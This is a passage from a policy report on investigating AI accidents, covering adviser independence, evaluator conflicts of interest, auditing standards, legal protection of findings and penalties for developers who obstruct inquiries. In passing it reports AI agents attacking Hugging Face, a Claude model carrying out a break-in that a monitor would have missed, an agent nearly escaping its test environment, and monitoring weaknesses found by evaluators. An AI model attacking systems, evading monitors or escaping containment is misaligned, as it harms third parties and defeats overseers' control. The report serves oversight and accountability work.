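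Ordinary users are harder to find a role for. The NTSB does not admit victims' families or their representatives. Cynthia Lebow, who led the RAND review, told Salon that admitting plaintiffs' lawyers would encourage a rush to sign up clients, and that families lack technical expertise in aircraft. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the TWA 800 families, asked why the NTSB should listen to the defendants but not the plaintiffs. His complaint has some merit for AI, because users may know things that no log contains, such as what they did after a chatbot gave them dangerous advice.

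An investigating body could take evidence and questions from users without making them parties. It could also publish the factual record as soon as fact-finding ends, which would shorten the developer's head start in any lawsuit. Kahl reports another useful suggestion from RAND, to let claimants ask for a case to be reconsidered if their lawsuits uncover new evidence about the cause.

A regulator has good reason to take part, because it may need to order a repair before the inquiry ends. The FAA is automatically entitled to join accident investigations for this reason. But engineers may say less in front of an agency that can fine their employer, and the regulator's own oversight may have contributed to the accident. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that aviation benefits from keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports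 or regulators tend to politicise them. An AI regulator could stay out of interviews but still receive safety information promptly, though it would probably see the records later, as the FAA does.

Rival developers have the expertise that the other candidates lack, but admitting them would cause the most trouble. The NTSB admits a manufacturer only if its products or activities had a part in the accident, so understanding aircraft is not enough. In an AI investigation, rivals could learn about one another's training methods and release plans, which they could copy or use to coordinate in ways that competition law forbids. The NTSB's rules let it share one party's confidential information with the others, and a developer that expected a competitor to read its training records would resist handing them over. A rival might also exaggerate the fault to win customers, or play it down because its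 own models have the same one.

Investigators could get some of the benefit without showing rivals any files. After the visa applications, they could have asked OpenAI and Google to give their own models a similar task, with a practice form that failed to load and a sealed imitation of the government site. If all the models had submitted the imitation form, the cause would more likely have been the design of the test or something the companies' training methods had in common. If only Claude had submitted it, the investigators would have had good reason to spend more time on Anthropic's training records.

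## Who can give investigators independent technical advice?

If the developer's engineers help establish the facts and its rivals cannot see the files, investigators need someone else to judge the engineers' explanations. They can use their own staff, appoint independent advisers, or ask government AI institutes or third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, often by agreement with the developers.

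| Source of advice | What it knows | Who pays | What an unwelcome finding could cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's own staff | Evidence, interviews and past cases | The public | Political support, or a later job at a developer |
| Appointed advisers | One subject in depth | The investigating body | Research grants or consulting work |
| Government AI institutes | Several developers' models, often before release | The government | Developers' voluntary cooperation |
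| Third-party evaluators | Current models, and the inside of some companies | Donors, governments or developers | Access, free credits or contracts |

An investigating body's own staff risk the least by contradicting a developer, but they probably know less about current models than other advisers do, because developers can pay engineers far more than a public agency can. The body still needs a few staff who can tell when an outside adviser is wrong. A professor who studies training-data attribution could help trace a failure to the data that contributed to it, though many academic AI researchers receive grants or computing time from developers, and few have trained a model as large as the one that failed.

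Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can compare a failure with what they have seen in other companies' models. According to *The Law of Stop*, the US center works with developers under voluntary agreements, which began in August 2024 and by May 2026 extended to Microsoft, Google and xAI. A developer could withdraw after a harsh report. An institute may also be less independent if it tested the failed model before release, or if its government wants the country's AI companies to do well.

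### What evaluators could lose

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies do give it "significant free tokens" to use their models. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth in their six days at OpenAI. METR could have paid for these itself with less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. Losing access to unreleased models and developers' private transcripts would hurt it much more, because donations cannot replace that access.

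Other evaluators do take developers' money. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules stop a developer from paying for a good result, but Apollo may still want more contracts from that developer.

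Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the lab's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations. But a donor whose wealth is mostly Anthropic shares could lose a lot of money if a report blamed Anthropic.

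An evaluator's earlier work can compromise its independence more than its funding does. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. In July that model ran some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and METR was soon investigating them. The agreed scope did not cover whether earlier tests should have predicted the behaviour. A full investigation would have covered this, and METR would then have been judging its own evaluation. A METR employee also spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and published the results in March. Anthropic later found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. If the employee had tested that monitor, they would be an important witness, but METR should not advise on why the monitor was inadequate.

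People in this field also know one another. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. The pool of experts is so small that METR's technical staff list now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who went to OpenAI in the summer as Redwood's chief scientist.

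The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a common standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to adopt and publish a policy on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access. He is probably right, because evaluators who disclose their conflicts still depend on being invited back.

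Some critics worry about bias in the other direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. An adviser with that view might be too quick to attribute an event to a dangerous motive in the AI when a broken test would explain it. An investigating body should therefore seek advisers who disagree with one another about AI risk.

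### The evaluators' record

The evaluators' best answer to doubts about their independence is that they have published findings the developers hosting them would not have welcomed. METR found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI. In November it reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as the year before, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted this with the chief executive's calls for restraint.

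That review also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider without the private report could not have made this correction. But Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence, so readers had to trust METR as they had to trust Anthropic before.

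METR has sometimes had to rely on the company too. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the review depended on, and METR could not publish the answers.

This record is good evidence that METR will publish bad news. METR may still soften its wording, since investigators from METR and Redwood admitted that concern about future invitations had affected some of their drafting. The record also comes mostly from reviews of risk and safeguards. A finding that a developer's negligence caused an accident would strain METR's relationship with that developer much more.

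### Which auditing standards carry over?

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed proposal for how outsiders should examine developers. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who might expect to do some of the auditing, although many of the proposed rules would restrict them.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, neither yet feasible, auditors would rely progressively less on trusting the company.

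An investigating body could borrow the idea behind the levels but should grade each finding separately, because a single grade for the whole investigation can hide differences in the evidence behind each finding. At OpenAI, for instance, investigators could use the message board to measure independently how many transcripts were missing, but their only evidence of motive was the agents' own words.

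| Proposal for audits | Use in an accident investigation |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing | Keep, and add disclosure of earlier work on the failed model |
| Standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor | Go further, and have the investigating body choose |
| Access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit | Keep, and add the logs and exact version from the failed run |
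| Freedom for auditors to change their methods and scope as issues emerge | Keep |
| A chance for the company to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions | Keep |
| A redacted report for the public, and the full one for the company's board and sometimes regulators | Give the investigating body everything, and let it decide on redactions |

The way auditors are paid is the part of auditing least suited to accident investigations. In other industries, the company being audited usually pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. This arrangement already creates a conflict of interest in annual audits, because a company that dislikes an audit can change auditors the next year. The conflict would be worse after an accident, when the company would be hiring the people who may decide whether it was at fault.

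### Experts and audits in the law

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They may come from the Act's scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members and is the closest thing in existing law to a roster of advisers. Article 68 requires panel members to have relevant expertise, to be independent of every AI provider and to publish a declaration of their interests.

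The panel can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk at EU level, but it can't demand a developer's documents itself and has to persuade the Commission to ask for them. National authorities can also call on the panel's experts, and may have to pay for their help.

It's also unclear how strictly the Commission would apply the independence rule to an evaluator that uses free credits. METR is already a contractor for the AI Office, advising it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. If the Office opened an inquiry into Claude, METR would also be working inside Anthropic.

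After an accident, the independent auditor that Illinois's SB 315 requires could explain the company's systems faster than almost any other outsider. But if the auditor had approved the safeguard that failed, it would have its own reputation to defend. Investigators should obtain the auditor's working papers and question its staff as witnesses, but get technical advice from someone else.

California's SB 813 would create a similar difficulty, because an organisation that had certified an AI system would be a poor choice to explain why that system failed. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI systems, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits. Legislators later reworked the plan around "independent verification organizations", so an investigating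 body should check the final text, and whether the bill became law, before relying on it.

### METR's call for independent investigations

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or reviewing them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 incidents across four developers in a report that May.

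Such an investigation would first establish how the agents had behaved, using much the same questions that METR and Redwood later brought to OpenAI. It would then look for the cause, examining whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

METR's list of necessary access is close to what an accident investigator needs. Researchers should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to run an AI classifier over the training data to count similar incidents during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested retraining without parts of the data. It expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months, after a narrower one that would give the public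 basic facts.

The proposal didn't give METR any leverage. The next day, METR and Redwood agreed to a visit that didn't cover training, and they could not run the main model. METR was also recommending work that it would be an obvious candidate to do, but this conflict of interest is small because METR takes no money from developers. The list would be more useful in an order from an investigating body than in a request from an evaluator that hopes to be invited back.

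### Evaluators inside the laboratory

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside every frontier developer, with access like an employee's. They would verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his company to the proposal at once, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

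Anthropic's own reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged their weakness: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Someone who works on site could notice an omission that a visitor would not suspect, such as the second set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed.

The company put the plan into practice in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and desks. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report, quotes the publication terms. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data,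 legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

These terms are much better than those OpenAI gave investigators in the summer, but they make an exception for privileged material. After an accident, Anthropic might be able to redact its most candid analysis if its lawyers had directed the internal inquiry.

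Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, as Gyges points out, and a bank has no such power over its supervisors. Even bank supervisors have had trouble staying independent. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. US law now makes some senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

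Embedding evaluators in a company also worsens the problem of their earlier work. Suppose METR's team watches a training run in January and sees nothing alarming, and the resulting model causes an accident in June. Nobody else outside the company would know more about the model, but investigators would have to ask whether the team missed a warning. Embedded evaluators would be most useful for raising the alarm and preserving evidence until investigators arrive, after which they should serve as witnesses rather than advisers.

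Funding can also compromise an adviser's independence. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to do similar work, though Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to avoid alarming its customers about AI.

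*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also proposed rules that would require a developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system of ratings and assignments would prevent companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. But an evaluator that the developer hires and pays has a financial tie to it, so the assignment system would work better if someone other than the developer paid the evaluator.

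### How to appoint advisers

An investigating body could use the following procedure.

1. Keep a standing roster. The body recruits and vets experts before anything goes wrong, and covers training, agent logs, computer security and company management. When an accident happens, it chooses from those without a conflict. The developer can point out a conflict within two working days but cannot veto anyone. Recruitment is urgent in the United States, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and experts who accept that work may no longer be eligible.

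2. Pay from a common fund. All large developers contribute, whether or not they have had an accident, and the body decides how to spend the money. The US regulator of national banks already pays for most of its work through fees on the banks.

The fund has to cover computing as well as fees. Suppose an inquiry employs six experts for 60 working days at $2,000 a day, and uses computing at the same daily rate as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI:

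Fees: 6 × 60 × $2,000 = $720,000

Computing: ($400,000 ÷ 6) × 60 = $4 million

Computing would make up about 85% of the cost, so a fund that paid only the experts would leave them dependent on the developer's free credits. Ten such inquiries a year would cost about $47 million, less than a quarter of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on its project with Accenture.

3. Require disclosure and recusal. Experts declare their own interests, their household's and their employer's, including free credits and major donors' stakes in AI companies. They update the declaration if anything changes, and the body publishes it with the report.

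| Connection to the developer | What the expert may do |
|---|---|
| Shares, current paid work or talks about a job | Nothing on this inquiry |
| Worked for the developer in the past two years | Answer factual questions as a witness |
| Tested or approved the failed model or safeguard | Answer factual questions as a witness |
| Employer depends on the developer for access or credits | Carry out a specific experiment, with an unconnected expert checking it |
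| Friend or former colleague of someone involved | Advise, but not interview that person or assess their work |

Experts should also agree not to work for the developer for a year after the report. The two-year and one-year periods are judgement calls. Longer ones would exclude many of the people who understand current models.

4. Protect the experts. The body pays their legal costs if a developer sues them over work done in good faith. No confidentiality agreement with a developer can stop them from giving the body relevant information. They also need protection from claims under anti-hacking laws or a product's terms of use when they carry out approved tests. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar safe harbour for auditors who follow good practice. If a developer cuts off an evaluator's other access soon after an unwelcome finding, it should have to explain why to the body.

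5. Publish without the developer's consent. The developer gets ten working days to identify factual errors, trade secrets and security risks. The body decides what to change and gives a reason for each redaction. An adviser who disagrees with the findings can publish a dissent under the same rules.

Under this procedure, METR could not have led a public inquiry into the Mythos 5 break-in, because it depended on Anthropic for access and had tested some of the company's monitors. It could have given evidence about those tests and run experiments alongside an expert with no close ties to it, though the body might have struggled to find one. If nobody on the roster is both qualified and unconnected, the body should appoint two people with different conflicts, such as one who relies on access to Anthropic and one who relies on access to a rival, and publish their disagreements.

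## How should cooperation be protected and obstruction punished?

Even a well-chosen adviser can judge only the evidence investigators receive. Before a developer decides how much to hand over, its lawyers will consider how much the evidence could cost the company in court and how likely anyone is to notice an omission. A legislature can influence that decision by limiting how plaintiffs use investigators' findings, increasing the penalties for concealment, and making concealment easier to detect.

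### What the law shields

Since at least 1958, US law has kept the conclusions of air accident investigators out of damages suits. Section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code now provides that no part of an NTSB accident report may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages". So a manufacturer that helps the NTSB find a design flaw doesn't have to worry that a plaintiff's lawyer will read the NTSB's conclusion to a jury.

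The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) applies the ban only to the report that contains the NTSB's own determinations, such as the probable cause. Courts may admit the investigators' factual reports, which are separate documents. The ban also covers only suits for damages, so it does not stop a prosecutor from using the report.

Suppose a similar law applied to the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that Anthropic's engineers really had written a message admitting that they forgot to exclude forms. A plaintiff could not quote the investigators' conclusion that the instructions caused the tip, but could still demand the message from Anthropic, because it existed before the investigation began. The law would keep Anthropic's cooperation from making the lawsuit worse without excusing the original mistake.

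Cockpit recordings have stronger protection because they capture people's private speech, sometimes in their last minutes. Section 1114 of the U.S. Code forbids the NTSB from publishing the recordings, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. In a lawsuit, a judge can give one side the recording only after reviewing it privately and deciding that a fair trial requires it. The judge must then limit its use to that case. An AI law could treat users' conversations and recorded staff meetings the same way. There is less reason to protect a model's reasoning trace, unless it repeats something private or would help an attacker.

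A 2024 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* (section 1114), extended the NTSB's duty to protect trade secrets to other confidential business information. The section also bars the NTSB from disclosing safety information that a company volunteers if the information is unrelated to an accident or incident investigation and disclosure would discourage companies from providing such information. This would be a good model for AI near misses. A developer could tell investigators about an agent that almost escaped its test environment without worrying that a journalist would get the account through a records request.

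The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion could make an inquiry harder to re-examine if a later failure suggests that its conclusion was wrong. An authority can reduce this problem by keeping hashes of the files and requiring the developer to keep the originals.

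Article 78 keeps a developer's documents confidential, but the Commission can still fine the developer over what they reveal. The American state laws are similar. California exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists a comparable exemption in Illinois. The attorney general in either state can still sue over what a report reveals.

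Leniency can also encourage cooperation. The EU AI Act's *Chapter XII* requires national authorities to consider how far a company cooperated and whether it reported the violation itself when they set a fine. A developer that expects a much smaller fine for coming forward has a reason to do so even when the evidence is damaging.

### What victims and prosecutors lose

The main objection to these protections is that they burden victims. The jury never hears the NTSB's conclusion about the cause, which is often the most credible one available, so a family that sues must hire its own experts to reach the same conclusion. Prosecutors worry that a company will tell a safety board everything and then argue that nobody else may use the information.

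The usual defense of keeping a safety board's analysis out of lawsuits is that plaintiffs can still use the facts. This mostly works in aviation, where an expert hired by a victim's family can examine the same wreckage and read the same factual reports as the board. It would work less well for AI, because an outside expert cannot rerun a frontier model without the developer's help. A plaintiff who got only the logs might be unable to show why the model failed.

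A legislature could treat the results of experiments as facts, separate from the investigators' analysis. For example, when Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 with altered evidence, the number of runs in which the model continued its attack would count as fact, while the company's explanation that the model had been reckless would count as analysis. An investigating body could publish the prompts, settings and results of every run, and keep only its own explanation out of court. Plaintiffs could then argue about what the results meant without running the model themselves.

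Interviews are harder to classify. An engineer who admits skipping a safety check has stated a fact, but engineers will make fewer admissions if plaintiffs can use them. A reasonable compromise would bar the use of interviews in damages suits but let plaintiffs obtain any record the engineer mentioned. The protection should not cover lies, nor should it cover a document merely because the company gave it to investigators. Otherwise, a developer could keep its most damaging emails out of damages suits by handing them over.

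This compromise still deprives victims of an admission by the engineer that might have won their case. That loss would be easier to dismiss if a subpoena could reliably get the same admission.

### Six kinds of obstruction

Developers can obstruct an investigation in several ways, which differ in how hard they are to prove:

| Conduct | Example | What investigators must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The developer will not let investigators run the model | That it had no lawful reason |
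| Delay | It promises transcripts "next week" for three months | That it could have delivered them sooner |
| Destruction | It lets automatic deletion continue after a preservation notice | That it knew it had to keep the logs |
| False statement | It denies that an agent had internet access | That the speaker knew this was untrue |
| Premature publicity | It announces a cause before the investigators have found one | Who released the information, and when |
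| Selective disclosure | It hands over 200 genuine transcripts and leaves out the 20 that matter | That the others exist, and that it left them out on purpose |

Refusal is the easiest form of obstruction to prove because the company does it openly. Selective disclosure is the hardest because every document the investigators receive is genuine. They have to learn that something is missing and then show that someone left it out deliberately. Boeing's failure to find its fuel-tank study, Anthropic's incomplete first scan and OpenAI's first set of transcripts all deprived investigators or the public of important evidence. Nobody has shown that any of these was deliberate, but a deliberate omission could look the same from outside.

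Developers can also use claims of secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) noted that such claims make the AI Act harder to enforce, and that some firms spread development across several companies to obscure which one is responsible. Under the Act, responsibility depends on who actually controls the system, which limits how well splitting up development works. Investigators should still address each request to the whole corporate group.

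Families have accused AI developers of withholding evidence after deaths. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in Connecticut after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the company had refused to provide the full record of his chats. The family knew about some of the chats because he had posted videos of them online. However, a company may have a genuine privacy reason not to give one person's conversations to another person's heirs.

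In another lawsuit, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, quoted his chats with ChatGPT in their complaint. OpenAI responded in November that they had quoted selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. An investigating body with the complete logs could have checked both sides' claims without publishing the conversations.

### Boeing's press briefing

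On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight near Portland, Oregon. Boeing joined the NTSB's investigation as a party and signed an agreement not to release investigative information. But on 25 June, Elizabeth Lund, a Boeing senior vice president, discussed the accident at a media briefing.

Two days later, the NTSB announced its response in *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to the information investigators were producing. The NTSB said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August, where Boeing could not question other participants. It also told the Justice Department, which was already investigating Boeing, about the disclosure. The NTSB could not fine the company, according to ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing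 information about 737 Max 9 investigation*.

In a letter to Boeing's chief executive, the NTSB (2024) called this its second warning of the year and said it had considered removing the company altogether. The letter also said that some of what Lund told reporters was inaccurate or unknown to the NTSB. If a company tells reporters facts that investigators have never heard, that suggests it also failed to share information with the investigators.

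The investigation was already missing evidence. In March, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing could find no record of the work on the door plug and that its security system had recorded over the relevant footage. Boeing said it normally kept such footage for 30 days. That explanation is plausible, but investigators often cannot tell routine deletion from deliberate destruction.

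The NTSB still finished its investigation after imposing the sanction, and in June 2025 it blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers. The same sanction would be weaker against an AI developer because the developer already has most of the logs and the only copy of the model, whereas Boeing depended on the NTSB for much of the factual record.

### Cruise's incomplete account

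On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car ran over her and stopped. It had not detected her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff met by video with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the morning after the crash. They described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part failed to play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA the video the same day, but it did not correct the omission that day or in its next report,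 ten days after the crash.

An official at the California Public Utilities Commission declared under penalty of perjury that they had requested information from Cruise on 5 October, received the video on 19 October, and heard nothing else from the company.

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Justice Department | $500,000, and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

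The California penalty was $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, the maximum available (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the California Public Utilities Commission asked it to explain why it should not pay more. NHTSA penalised Cruise for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Under the agreement with the Justice Department, prosecutors can revive the criminal charge if Cruise breaks its promises, which include cooperating with investigations and running a safety compliance programme.

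These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, but Cruise lost far more in other ways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits within weeks of the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. The chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Losing regulators' trust was very expensive for Cruise because it needed their permission to operate, which most AI developers do not need.

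The case also shows why intent is hard to establish. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, concluded that the staff had meant to let regulators learn what happened from the video and had not known that they failed to see all of it. That may be true, but the staff also left the dragging out of a written report that had to describe what happened after the crash. Cruise admitted responsibility for the criminal charge. Without the video, NHTSA might not have known that the report was incomplete.

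### What each sanction can do

Removing a party from an investigation punishes a company only if it wants to stay. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, after Tesla published information about the crash. Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw. An AI developer could also withdraw if it prefers to speak freely or its engineers learn little from taking part. Investigators would then lose its engineers' help, so they should threaten removal only if they can continue without it.

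A court can order a company to hand over evidence, but the company can resist for years, as Transocean and ExxonMobil did. A daily penalty could make delay less attractive. EU competition law allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, that would be up to about $6.8 million a day, compared with the $7,500 a day that California charged Cruise.

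Penalty amounts in current AI law vary enormously. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines for developers of general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* gives California's penalties, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives Illinois's.

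| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Refusing the Commission's request for information or access to the model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, national authorities | Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | 1% of worldwide annual turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher for large companies |
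| California SB 53 | Failing to report an incident, making certain false statements, or breaking the company's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Violations of its reporting and transparency duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Violations of its reporting, transparency and audit duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

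The 1% fine will matter little at first because, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, the EU has adopted the proposed delay to the duties on high-risk systems.

The state penalties were once much larger. California's maximum was $10 million until legislators cut it while the bill was under discussion, according to the California Assembly, and New York's maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The state laws also punish developers for failing to report or to tell the public the truth about serious risks, rather than for failing to cooperate with an accident investigator. New York, for example, prohibits materially false statements about "catastrophic risk", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident,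 so that prohibition might not cover a false statement about why a model filed twenty visa applications.

Besides being large, the EU's 3% fine applies to negligence as well as intent, so the Commission could fine a developer for an incomplete answer without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. This makes the fine the most practical answer to selective disclosure. But a developer that expects a fine for every honest mistake may answer slowly and say as little as possible. A law could avoid this by waiving the fine when a company corrects an error promptly, before investigators find it. Anthropic's correction of its July account would have qualified, while Cruise would have lost the waiver when its second report repeated the omission.

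Fines on a company may not deter a manager from hiding evidence, because the shareholders pay them. Criminal liability can fall on the manager personally. US law allows up to 20 years in prison for falsifying or destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission. The agency was investigating an earlier data breach at Uber when hackers stole the details of 57 million users and drivers, and Sullivan hid the second breach from the agency. The case came to light because Uber's new management disclosed that breach. A judge sentenced Sullivan to probation.

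Prosecutors had to prove that Sullivan acted deliberately, and that is the right standard. An engineer who fears prison for overlooking a log will ask for a lawyer before answering any questions. Criminal penalties should therefore be reserved for knowingly lying and for deliberately destroying or concealing evidence.

The last option is to draw an inference against whoever withheld the evidence. In US federal courts, if a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable. This is fair in a lawsuit, where the court has to decide for one side, but it could mislead a safety investigation. Suppose a developer refused to show why its model filed a visa application. If investigators presumed that the model had knowingly used the real form, they might recommend changes to its training when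 the fault was in the test software.

If a developer withholds evidence and the investigating body cannot establish the cause of a failure, the body should report this and specify what was withheld. It can still recommend precautions against the worst plausible explanation until the developer produces the evidence. This would give the developer a reason to cooperate without requiring the body to present a guess as a finding.

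### When concealment pays

A company that cared only about money would conceal evidence unless the expected penalty exceeded the gain:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the concealment and punishes it, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by hiding the evidence. For example, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could avoid $20 million in damages by leaving out some transcripts.

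| | $1 million cap | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Largest gain it can outweigh when p is 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| Value of p needed to outweigh a $20 million gain | Impossible, even at 100% | About 1.3% |

California caps fines at $1 million per violation, an amount the developer earns in less than 11 minutes. The developer would have to commit 1,500 violations before its total fines could match the EU maximum.

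This version of the condition assumes that the company keeps its gain even if somebody catches it. Often it will not, because the hidden transcripts come out and the victims sue after all. Concealment then saves the $20 million only when it succeeds, and the condition becomes:

p × F > (1 − p) × G

With the $1 million cap, the chance of detection would have to exceed about 95%. That is no longer impossible, but regulators should not count on a detection rate that high.

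The European maximum fine would deter little if companies expected actual fines to be far lower. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the violation when it sets a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the amount. If the Commission imposed a hundredth of the maximum, or $15 million, a company that kept a $20 million gain from the violation would still profit, even if it were certain to be caught.

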